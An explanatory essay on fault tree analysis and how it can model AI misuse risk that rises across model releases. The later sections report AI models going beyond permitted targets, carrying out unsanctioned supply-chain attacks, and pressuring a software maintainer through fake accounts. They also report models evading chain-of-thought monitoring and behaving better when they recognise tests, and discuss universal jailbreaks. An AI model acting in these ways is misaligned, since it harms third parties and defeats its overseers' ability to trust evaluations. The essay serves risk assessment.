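# Static fault trees and time-dependent risk from rising AI capabilities

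## What is a fault tree, and what does it assume about time?

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The event is at the top, the causes are at the bottom, and AND and OR symbols connect them. If engineers can assign a probability to each cause, they can calculate the probability of the event. Safety engineers draw fault trees for missiles, nuclear reactors, aircraft and spacecraft, usually to estimate how likely an accident is and which parts of a design contribute most to it.

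Researchers have also applied fault trees to catastrophes involving artificial intelligence. A reactor changes little from one year to the next, but an AI developer may release several models in a year, each more capable than the last, and change the safeguards around them. A probability computed for one model may therefore be a poor guide to its successor. How much of a fault tree remains valid after such changes depends on its assumptions about time. Engineers often call ordinary fault trees "static", but the word covers several assumptions, some much easier to drop than others.

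### Origins

The method came out of the American nuclear missile programme, where the Air Force wanted to know whether the Minuteman launch control system could fire a missile by accident. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, revised in 1963, credits the idea of fault trees to a launch control safety study that Bell Telephone Laboratories finished on 15 September 1962. Ericson (1999), in a history of the method, dates its development to about 1961 and credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs. The two dates are compatible if the work began a year or so before the report.

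The nuclear industry was the next to take up fault trees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began teaching a course on system safety and reliability to its staff and contractors in 1975, and it published the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) two years after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo project found an unacceptably low chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely, and this result put NASA off numerical risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The 2002 handbook is NASA's revision of the nuclear regulator's.

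### From the top event to the minimal cut sets

An analyst begins by defining the top event, the unwanted event that the tree will explain. The definition has to be exact. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, the top event is that fewer than two pumps start and run for 12 hours.

The analyst then works backwards in small steps, looking only for the immediate causes at each step. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the example of a dry tap. Either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The water company may turn out to have cut off the supply, but that isn't an immediate cause. If no water is reaching the tap, the analyst moves one step up the pipe and asks again. The process stops at basic events, the causes to which the analyst can assign a probability or a rate directly.

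Gates join the events. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens. The event above an AND gate happens if all of them happen. The event above a voting gate happens if at least a stated number of them happen, such as two out of three. A voting gate is shorthand. In the two-out-of-three case, an analyst could get the same result by joining each pair of events with an AND gate and putting the three AND gates under an OR gate.

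Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey *Fault Tree Analysis* uses the example of a small computer with one system bus, one power supply, two processors of which it needs one, and three memory units of which it needs two. (The survey also counts a failure only while somebody is using the computer, a condition left out here.) Working through the tree's gates gives its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. The computer has six: the bus alone, the power supply alone, both processors together, and each of the three pairs of memory units.

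The list is useful even without numbers. A cut set with a single member means that one fault is enough to cause the system failure. If the shared power supply fails, for example, the second processor doesn't help. Cut sets made up of identical parts are also a concern, because one manufacturing defect could disable all the parts at once.

### The arithmetic

For independent events, an AND gate multiplies probabilities. Three causes with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 all happen together with probability 0.012. For an OR gate with two independent inputs A and B, the rule is

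P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B),

where the last term removes the double counting of cases in which both happen. If the combination just computed feeds an OR gate along with another cause of probability 0.1, the result is 0.012 + 0.1 − 0.0012, or 0.1108.

Large trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets, which makes subtracting every overlap laborious. Most software therefore uses the rare-event approximation, which multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds up the results. It overestimates the true probability, but works well when the probabilities are small. In the computer example, if each memory unit fails with probability 0.1, the approximation gives 0.03 for the loss of two or more units, against a true value of 0.028. With ten independent cut sets of probability 0.1 each, it gives 1, while the true value is about 0.65. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise using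 a more exact method once the sum passes 0.1.

Independence is the more dangerous assumption because it usually makes the estimated risk too low rather than too high. If B happens whenever A does, the probability of both is P(A), which may be many times P(A)P(B). The analyst can't tell from the shape of the tree whether events are linked in this way, so someone who knows the system has to look for shared causes and add them to the tree.

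### From a rate to a probability

Some basic events have a probability per use, such as the chance that a relief valve sticks when the pressure rises. Others can happen at any moment and are naturally described by a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet.

To turn a hazard rate λ(t) into a probability, divide the period into short slices of length Δt. The chance of getting through one slice, having got through all the earlier ones, is about 1 − λ(t)Δt. Multiply these chances together and let the slices shrink, and the product approaches e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. H is the cumulative hazard. The probability that the event happens at some point in the period is then

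P = 1 − e^(−H).

When the hazard rate is constant, H is λt and the formula becomes 1 − e^(−λt). This is close to λt when λt is below about 0.1, so engineers often treat a small yearly rate as if it were a yearly probability.

A constant failure rate is the standard assumption in fault tree work. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that the manufacturer has already run the parts long enough to weed out early failures, and the parts have not yet begun to wear out, so failures occur at random. The general formula holds without these conditions. If the hazard rate rises linearly from zero, so that λ(t) = kt, the cumulative hazard H is kt²/2, and doubling the period quadruples it.

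### An illustrative example: release 1

Applying the method to an AI model requires a few terms from AI safety. A release is a version of a model that a developer makes available to users. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a security flaw without human help. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a cause from leading to harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, account monitoring, or access rules. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires new safeguards or a new assessment.

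This example uses invented numbers for an imaginary model, release 1. The top event is major harm from deliberate misuse. The model faces five serious misuse attempts each year. A filter misses 10% of them, and monitoring then misses 20% of what the filter let through. Of the attempts that get past both, 1% cause major harm.

| Step | Illustrative value | Attempts left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse attempt | 5 a year | 5 |
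| Filter misses it | 10% | 0.5 |
| Monitoring misses it too | 20% | 0.1 |
| It causes major harm | 1% | 0.001 |

The hazard rate for the top event is 0.001 a year, or one case of major harm in a thousand years if nothing changed. The formula gives a probability of 0.0009995 over one year and about 0.00995 over ten. This fault tree is very simple, with four basic events under one AND gate and a single minimal cut set containing all four.

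The four events aren't all of the same type, though. The attempt is an initiating event, and the failures of the filter and the monitoring are enabling events, which only let it continue. Ruijters and Stoelinga illustrate the difference with an oil platform, where a burst pipe causes a spill unless something prevents it, while an emergency valve stuck open only fails to prevent it. In release 1, the initiating event has a rate, and the filter and the monitoring each have a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safeguard doesn't work when needed.

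Confusing rates with probabilities gives a wrong answer. The textbook AND gate takes probabilities, so an analyst might replace "five attempts a year" with the probability of at least one attempt, which is 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.993. Multiplying that by the other three numbers gives about 0.0002, a fifth of the correct result, because the calculation leaves out every attempt after the first. Keeping the rate avoids this error and gives the top event as a frequency, which Stamatelatos and colleagues allow for.

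The 20% is the share that monitoring misses among attempts that have already passed the filter. If the developer had instead measured monitoring on all attempts and found that it missed 20% of them, using that figure here would assume that the two safeguards fail independently. They may well not, because a request worded cleverly enough to get past the filter may also evade monitoring. In the worst case, monitoring would miss everything the filter missed, and the rate would be 0.005 a year, five times as high.

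The final 1%, the share of unblocked attempts that lead to major harm, depends on what the attacker could have done alone and on how much the model adds. A capability evaluation gives evidence about how much the model adds.

The figure of 0.001 is an estimate for one model, one scale of deployment and one set of safeguards, and it stays correct only while all three stay the same.

### Three meanings of "static"

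When someone calls a fault tree static, they may mean that its numbers are fixed, that its logic does not depend on the order in which things fail, or that its set of branches is fixed.

People usually put fixed numbers in fault trees, but the method doesn't require them. Analysts accounted for time from the beginning. Boeing's Minuteman plan assumed that a fault would last 48 hours if routine maintenance would find and repair it, and longer if only a periodic test would reveal it. When Boeing adapted the method to aircraft, it also considered how failure rates change during a flight. Its *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for designers and managers, notes that an engine fails more often at full power than at idle, and plots a component's failure rate through ten stages of a flight, from engine start to shutdown. NASA's handbook has a similar curve for the space shuttle's ascent. The risk per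 second from the solid rockets starts high, falls, and rises again towards the end of their burn, while the risk from the main engines stays roughly level.

In their section on phases and time, Stamatelatos and colleagues note that most software of the day calculated one total probability for a whole mission and could not divide it up. They call this "not the limitation of the fault tree model itself" and describe ways around it. One is to split a basic event into "happens in interval 1" and "happens in interval 2", join the two with an OR gate, and give each interval its own length and failure rate. The analyst then sorts the minimal cut sets by the interval in which the accident occurs. A cut set with one failure in interval 1 and another in interval 2 belongs to interval 2, because the accident does not occur until the later failure.

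Dividing failures by time interval multiplies the number of cut sets. A cut set of four failures, spread over twelve monthly intervals, becomes 12⁴, or 20,736, cut sets. The alternative is to solve the tree again for each interval, using the probability that each part had already failed by the start of that interval. The handbook describes this as basically a Markov analysis, and engineers do something similar for missions with distinct phases. Software has also improved since 2002. At least one of the commercial programs that Ruijters and Stoelinga review computes how a system's reliability changes over time.

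The calculation is easy for release 1. Suppose, again as an illustration, that attackers learn from one another and the filter's miss rate jumps from 10% to 20% halfway through the year. The hazard rate is then 0.001 per year for the first six months and 0.002 per year for the rest. The cumulative hazard for the year is 0.0005 + 0.001, or 0.0015, and the probability of major harm is just under 0.0015. The structure of the tree is unchanged, and only the filter's miss rate now depends on the date.

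The order of failures is harder to represent, because an ordinary AND gate records only that two events have both happened, not which came first. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a machine with a spare and a switch that brings the spare into use. If the switch breaks before the main unit fails, the spare can't be used and the system stops. If the main unit fails first, the switch brings in the spare, and the system keeps running even if the switch later breaks.

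In simple cases, the analyst can get around this by adding the condition "switch fails before main unit" and calculating its probability separately. If the switch and main unit have constant failure rates λ_S and λ_M, that probability is λ_S/(λ_S + λ_M). But the analyst is then reasoning about order outside the AND and OR gates, which soon becomes difficult when the events are themselves the outputs of other gates. Dynamic fault trees exist largely to include that reasoning in the diagram.

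Release 1 avoids the problem because its safeguards have probabilities of failure on demand, which refer to the moment of the attempt. The problem would return if the analyst instead modeled monitoring as failing permanently at a random moment in the year, with one dangerous attempt passing the filter at another random moment. An AND gate with the inputs "monitoring breaks down this year" and "an attempt passes the filter this year" would count every such pair, but the attempt came first in half of them, while the monitoring was still working.

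The hardest assumption to escape is the set of branches. The NASA handbook calls a fault tree a "snapshot" of a system at a given time, and the analyst is supposed to record which version of the design it covers. Even for that version, the tree is meant to include only the faults that the analyst judged realistic. New data about the existing branches can change their numbers but can't add a missing branch. The nuclear industry commonly updates the numbers in its trees this way as plants age and defects come to light.

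An analyst who expects a change can build it into the tree with a "house event", a switch that turns part of the tree on or off for a particular interval. A tree can therefore include a branch that takes effect only next year, but only if someone has thought of that branch. Even combinations that the analyst did include can be lost, because software for very large trees often skips cut sets whose probability falls below some cutoff, such as one in a trillion. If the underlying probabilities later rise, a skipped cut set may start to matter. Updating the numbers in the saved list of cut sets won't restore it, so the analyst has to solve the whole tree again.

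In release 1, every path to major harm starts with a person trying to misuse the model. That may be accurate when the analyst draws the tree. But with no misuse attempts, the tree would give a hazard rate of zero, even for a later model that could cause major harm without anyone intending it.

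## What changes between model releases, and which parts of a fault tree does it affect?

The rate of 0.001 a year for release 1 is a snapshot estimate, which the analyst calculates once and then leaves unchanged. In 2026 the models, the scale of deployment and the safeguards all changed every few months at the leading developers. Some of these changes only make a number in the tree wrong, which is easy to fix once somebody has measured the new value. Others alter how events depend on one another, or open a path to harm that the tree doesn't contain.

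| Part of the tree | A change that alters it | What the analyst has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic-event probability | A more capable model makes an unblocked attempt more likely to succeed | Replace a probability |
| Frequency of attempts | More people use the model, or attempts become cheaper | Replace a rate |
| Failure on demand | A new release resists trick prompts less well | Measure the safeguard again |
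| Dependence between events | One trick starts to defeat two safeguards | Measure the safeguards together |
| Gate | A similar model becomes available without a filter or monitoring | Redraw part of the tree |
| Set of branches | A model starts to take harmful actions that no user asked for | Notice the new path, then add it |

### Capability

In the running example, capability mainly affects the last basic event, the 1% of unblocked attempts that cause major harm. Nobody can measure that share directly, so the analyst has to infer it from evaluations of how well a model performs tasks that an attacker would need.

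METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed recent evidence on the pace of change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's conclusions at length. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

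The 1.9 is less certain than that interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of the conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

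None of these figures can go straight into a fault tree, because they measure the speed of improvement on benchmarks, and no formula converts points on an index into a share of attempts that cause harm. They do suggest how quickly the 1% goes out of date. At twice the pace, progress that used to take a year takes six months, so delays in publication matter more. On 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July, by then almost four months old, was low.

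METR also tracks time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human would need, that it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

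Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, though, because evaluators prefer tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons therefore greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports him on the level of capability. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents had a success rate of 46% on internal research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These tasks are much shorter than a working week, and the agents still failed more often than they succeeded. But in March the rates were only 23% and 13%, so even with this lower measure of capability, a probability set in March would have been badly out of date by October.

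Simulated attacks give results closer to the inputs a fault tree requires. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and completed an industrial control network range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10.

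Ten attempts is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes out of 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10, so the improvement on the corporate network, taken alone, could be luck. The institute's latest result is harder to attribute to luck. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never compromised it.

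It would be a mistake to copy that 100% into the tree, because the test conditions differ from those of a real attack:

- The institute switched the models' safeguards off. For this basic event that is the right choice, since the tree already includes the filter and the monitoring, and a test with safeguards on would count them twice.
- Nobody was defending the network. Real defenders might notice an intruder and cut off access, so the tree needs another basic event for their failure to do so.
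- A setup error gave the models extra starting access. The analyst has to add the probability that an attacker gets that far without it.

The size of the jump also depends on the difficulty of the task. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same challenges, which used real software and hardware. In its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success rises from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved an elite challenge. An attack that requires a single easy step therefore became 4.5 times as likely to succeed, while one that requires an elite step may have become no more likely to succeed. If an attack has several steps, its chance of success can grow by a larger factor than that of any single step. Three hard steps in a row, if independent, would succeed 0.5% of the time at the old rate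 and 5.9% at the new one, a twelvefold increase. The last basic event in the running example combines many such steps, so its probability could plausibly rise much faster than scores on individual tasks.

Extrapolating the trend is of limited help because the trend itself keeps changing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the earlier estimate implies growth by a factor of 2.8, and the later one by a factor of 5.9. In May, AISI said that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. It has also shown that measured capability changes when evaluators let agents use more computing power, and in July it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Analysts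 therefore need to record the computing budget behind a success rate and check the transcripts for cheating before entering the rate in a fault tree.

### Scale of deployment

More users can mean more misuse attempts, which enter the tree through its initiating event. In October 2025, Tech.eu reported that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* reports that Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than 1 billion in the year to October 2026. Both companies' user numbers grew by roughly half in a year.

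Serious attempts could easily grow faster than the user base. If they grew in proportion to it, release 1's five a year would become seven or eight. The increase could be larger because someone who had no use for a weaker model may try a stronger one, and a publicised success is likely to attract imitators. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the institute's hardest network also cost only $168, cheap enough for a criminal group to try repeatedly.

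For accidents, exposure is the amount of work that models do without close supervision, not the number of users. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and use at the 90th percentile more than doubled to $23,000. Few people use AI as heavily as OpenAI's researchers, but their figures show that exposure can grow much faster than the number of users.

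Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, change a gate as well as a number. Release 1's filter and monitoring run on the developer's computers. A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer faces neither, so the AND gate on that path has two inputs, the attempt and the harm, instead of four. Adding a new safeguard at a capability threshold would instead add an input to the gate. Developers can try to protect the model itself by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning, in which a user trains the model further.

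A lack of safeguards can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose someone publishes an open-weight model as capable as release 1, and people make one serious attempt a year with it. If nothing blocks the attempt and it has a 1% chance of causing major harm, the rate of major harm from this path is 0.01 a year. That's ten times the rate for release 1, with a fifth as many attempts.

How soon this path opens depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared their general benchmark scores with those of publicly available closed models. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a gap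 of six to seven months for cyber abilities. In July, AISI had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but it cautioned that open-weight models might not reproduce the jumps that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

For a tree about cyberattacks, the cyber figures are the better guide. If release 1 is the leading model on 1 January, a three-month lag opens the open-weight path for nine months of that year and adds 0.0075 to the cumulative hazard. A seven-month lag opens it for five months and adds about 0.0042. An analyst could represent the delay with a house event that switches the branch on at the expected date. Switching it off later would be much harder to justify, since a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

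### Safeguards

Developers often strengthen their safeguards because a model has become more dangerous. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework, so it had scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls. Better safeguards lower the probability of failure on demand, which offsets some of the risk added by the rise in capability.

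A new release can also make a safeguard worse. In the system card (safety document) for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported "regressions in jailbreak resistance", meaning that trick prompts more often got the models to answer requests they should refuse. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, but thezvi thinks this only partly fixed the problem. An analyst who reused the previous model's miss rate would have been too optimistic, even though OpenAI hadn't set out to weaken the safeguard.

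Sometimes the model changes but the safeguard stays the same. One way to supervise an AI agent is to monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. The monitor's failure rate depends on both the monitor and the model, so it needs to be measured again for each new model.

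Changes in dependence are harder to spot, because each safeguard may look as good as before when tested alone. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attempts on average. Each attempt might have its own one-in-ten chance of getting through, or there might be a one-in-ten chance each year that a universal jailbreak is circulating and lets every attempt through. With five attempts a year, the expected number past the filter is 0.5 either way, but in the second case either all five get through or none do. If the same jailbreak also hides the requests from monitoring, the two safeguards fail together, which is the worst case calculated earlier for release 1.

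More capable models can also give attackers a way around a safeguard that still works as designed. Some developers of biological AI tools restrict who may use them. In October 2026 AISI tested whether coding agents could re-create published tools of this kind from limited information, and considered what that would mean for access controls. If agents can do this, an access rule may keep every unauthorised person away from the original tool and still not prevent misuse. Lowering the rule's failure probability wouldn't help, because an attacker who uses a re-created tool doesn't have to get past the rule.

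### Harm that no user asked for

The tree for release 1 covers only deliberate misuse. An incident during an AISI cyber test in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that this will be enough for later models. Without being asked, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and AISI says no harm resulted.

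To cover such cases, the analyst has to put an OR gate under the top event, with deliberate misuse on one side and unrequested harmful action by a model on the other. The new branch has its own initiating event, whose frequency depends on the number of tasks agents carry out rather than the number of criminals. Filtering users' requests does little to reduce the risk on this branch, because the request may be harmless.

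Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, describe the general problem as a "time-varying failure surface". Unlike a pump, an AI system may discover and exploit a weakness that its designers never considered. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, also object that current risk models can't adjust their probability distributions adaptively. That is largely a problem of practice, because the mathematics of fault trees allows an analyst to give each release its own probabilities, if somebody measures them. The problem that Wisakanto and colleagues raise is more fundamental, because recalculating probabilities can't add a branch that nobody has thought of.

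Once the branch is in the tree, it can be difficult to tell whether a new release makes it more or less likely. OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. On 28 September 2026, however, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on.)

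Both results can be correct because the tests put the model in different situations. OpenAI based its test on an incident it already knew about, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. Giving each situation its own basic event would be safer than looking for one number for how well behaved a model is.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 when the institute replayed the scenario, but more often said they were being tested. They may be safer, but they may also behave better when they recognise a test, which would make the measured attack rate lower than the rate in ordinary use. Suppose that a model never attacks when it recognises a test and attacks 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the tests, evaluators measure a rate of 10%. If its successor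 behaves in the same way but recognises 80% of the tests, they measure 4%, even though the rate outside the tests is still 20%.

AISI's replays of the incident with Mythos 5 count somewhat against this explanation. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate, so its behavior doesn't seem to have depended much on thinking the target was fictional. But this can't settle how the newer models would act if they saw no sign of a test. The problem isn't limited to Claude, since OpenAI reports more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. For now, it would be reasonable to treat the lower rate as an optimistic estimate and also calculate the risk with the older, higher rate.

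### Releases 2 and 3 of the example

The running example now covers two more releases, each of which replaces the previous one. The numbers are again invented, and the tree still has only its misuse branch, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Illustrative value | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse attempts per year | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Filter misses | 10% | 5% | 5% |
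| Monitoring then misses | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Unblocked attempts that cause major harm | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Cases of major harm per year | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

In release 2, the developer halves the filter's miss rate, but the risk still rises fivefold because there are twice as many attempts and each unblocked attempt is five times as likely to cause major harm. To hold the rate of major harm at 0.001 with the filter alone, the developer would have had to cut the filter's miss rate to 1%. For release 3, the miss rate would have to be no more than 0.125%.

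Suppose that each release is available for four months, a third of a year. The cumulative hazard for the year is

H = (0.001 + 0.005 + 0.04)/3 = 0.0153,

and the probability of major harm is 1 − e^(−0.0153), or 1.52%. An analyst who calculated the risk for release 1 in January and never looked at it again would have reported 0.1%, about a fifteenth of that. Release 3 accounts for 87% of the year's cumulative hazard, although it is available only for the last four months.

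A snapshot of release 3 would instead overestimate this year's risk. Its rate of 0.04 corresponds to a yearly probability of 3.9%, but people spent eight months of the year using safer models. That figure would be right for the following year only if no release 4 appeared and nothing else changed.

### The error from averaging the inputs

Averaging each input over the year and running the tree once gives a rate that is 12% too low. The averages are 11.67 attempts, a 6.67% miss rate for the filter, a 20% miss rate for monitoring, and an 8.67% chance that an unblocked attempt causes major harm. Their product is 0.0135 a year, while the true mean rate is 0.0153.

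The reason is that the inputs move together. Release 3 has both the most attempts and the most harm per unblocked attempt, and averaging them separately hides the fact that the high values coincide. For any two quantities X and Y,

mean of XY = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high at the same time. Multiplying the averages leaves it out.

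In the example, attempts times the chance of harm is 0.05 for release 1, 0.5 for release 2 and 4 for release 3, with a mean of 1.52. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of harm gives 1.01, which is a third too low. The final error is smaller because the filter improves after release 1, as attempts and harm rise. The filter's average miss rate is therefore higher than its miss rate when attempts and harm are highest, and using that average offsets part of the underestimate. If the filter had missed 10% throughout the year, multiplying the averages would have given 0.0202 instead of 0.0303, and the error would have been the full third.

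To avoid the problem, the analyst should calculate a rate for each release, then average the rates, weighting each by how long the release was in use. Forecasts can have the same problem. Analysts often give each uncertain input a range and have a computer draw thousands of random values from it. If attempts and capability rise together in reality but the program draws them independently, it will pair many highly capable models with few attempts, and the average risk will again be too low.

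## What can dynamic fault trees represent that static ones cannot?

In the calculations for releases 1, 2 and 3, each safeguard has a fixed chance of working on each attempt. Real safeguards can also break down and stay broken, be replaced by a backup, or fail together because of a single fault. To include these cases, an analyst must track what has already failed, and sometimes in what order. A dynamic fault tree is a fault tree with extra gates that track this.

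*Dynamic Fault-Tree Models for Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd, 1992) sets out the method for computers with critical uses, such as those in military aircraft. These computers carry spare processors and reorganise themselves after a fault. Engineers could already analyse them with Markov models, which describe how a system moves from one state to another, but building such a model by hand was tedious and easy to get wrong. With this method, the engineer drew a tree instead, and HARP, a program from Duke University and NASA, converted it into a Markov model and solved it.

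### Priority-AND gates

The event above a priority-AND gate happens only if both inputs happen, the left one first. If the right input happens first, the event can no longer happen. The idea goes back to a 1976 paper by Fussell, Aber and Rahl.

This gate suits the earlier problem in which monitoring breaks down at some point in the year and a dangerous attempt passes the filter at another. Call the breakdown A and the attempt B. The attempt goes unnoticed only if A comes before B. Suppose that A and B are independent and have constant rates a and b. The chance that B happens in a short slice of time around u, with A already past, is b e^(−bu)(1 − e^(−au)) times the length of the slice. Adding up the slices from 0 to t gives

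P(A before B, both by t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) − [b/(a + b)](1 − e^(−(a+b)t)).

With illustrative rates of a = 1 and b = 2 per year, the probability over one year is 0.231. An ordinary AND gate gives 0.547, more than twice as much.

Stamatelatos and colleagues give the ratio a/(a + b) as the probability that a switch fails before the main unit, which is correct if there is no deadline. Here the ratio is one third, and multiplying 0.547 by it gives 0.182. This is about a fifth lower than the formula's answer, because the year ends before some of the events have happened. The error can be much larger when both events are rare. In the years when both happen, each order is then about equally likely whatever the rates, so the right multiplier is close to one half. If B's rate were 99 times A's, the ratio would be one hundredth, and the answer would be about fifty times too low.

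The gate can also give misleading results. Raising b from 2 to 10 lowers the result from 0.231 to 0.091, as if more attempts made the system safer. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that priority-AND gates can behave this way and that it often indicates a modelling error, as it does here. When attempts are frequent, the first one will probably arrive while monitoring still works, and the gate ignores every later attempt, even though real attackers can try again.

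### Sequence gates

A sequence gate handles repeated attempts correctly. It prevents the event on the right from happening until the event on the left has happened. *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) explains that a priority-AND gate allows its inputs to happen in any order but responds to only one order, while a sequence gate removes the other orders from the model.

If attempts arrive at a constant rate, the number that came before the breakdown makes no difference to how soon the next one comes. The analyst can therefore start the clock for attempts when monitoring breaks down. The chance that monitoring breaks down and at least one attempt follows within the period is

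1 − (b e^(−at) − a e^(−bt))/(b − a).

With the same rates as before, this is 0.400 over one year. Raising b to 10 now increases it to 0.591, as expected.

Sequence gates are also useful for steps that can't happen in any other order. For example, a thief has to steal a copy of a model before fine-tuning it to remove its refusals.

### Spare gates

A spare gate has a main unit and one or more backups, which take over from left to right. The event above the gate happens when the main unit has failed and no backup is available. Dugan and colleagues introduced the gate for cold spares, which can't fail until they come into use. Later versions also cover warm spares, which fail at a reduced rate while waiting, and hot spares, which fail at the full rate throughout.

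Suppose a developer's main monitoring system has a failure rate of 1 a year and its backup has a rate of 2 a year when in use (both rates are again illustrative). The chance of losing both within a year is 0.400 if the backup is cold, 0.497 if it fails at half its normal rate while waiting, and 0.547 if it is hot. The cold figure matches the sequence gate, because the backup can't fail first, and the hot figure matches the ordinary AND gate.

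The right choice for software isn't obvious. A backup filter doesn't wear out while it is switched off, but attackers may meanwhile develop attacks it can't detect. Treating it as a cold spare would then underestimate the risk of failure.

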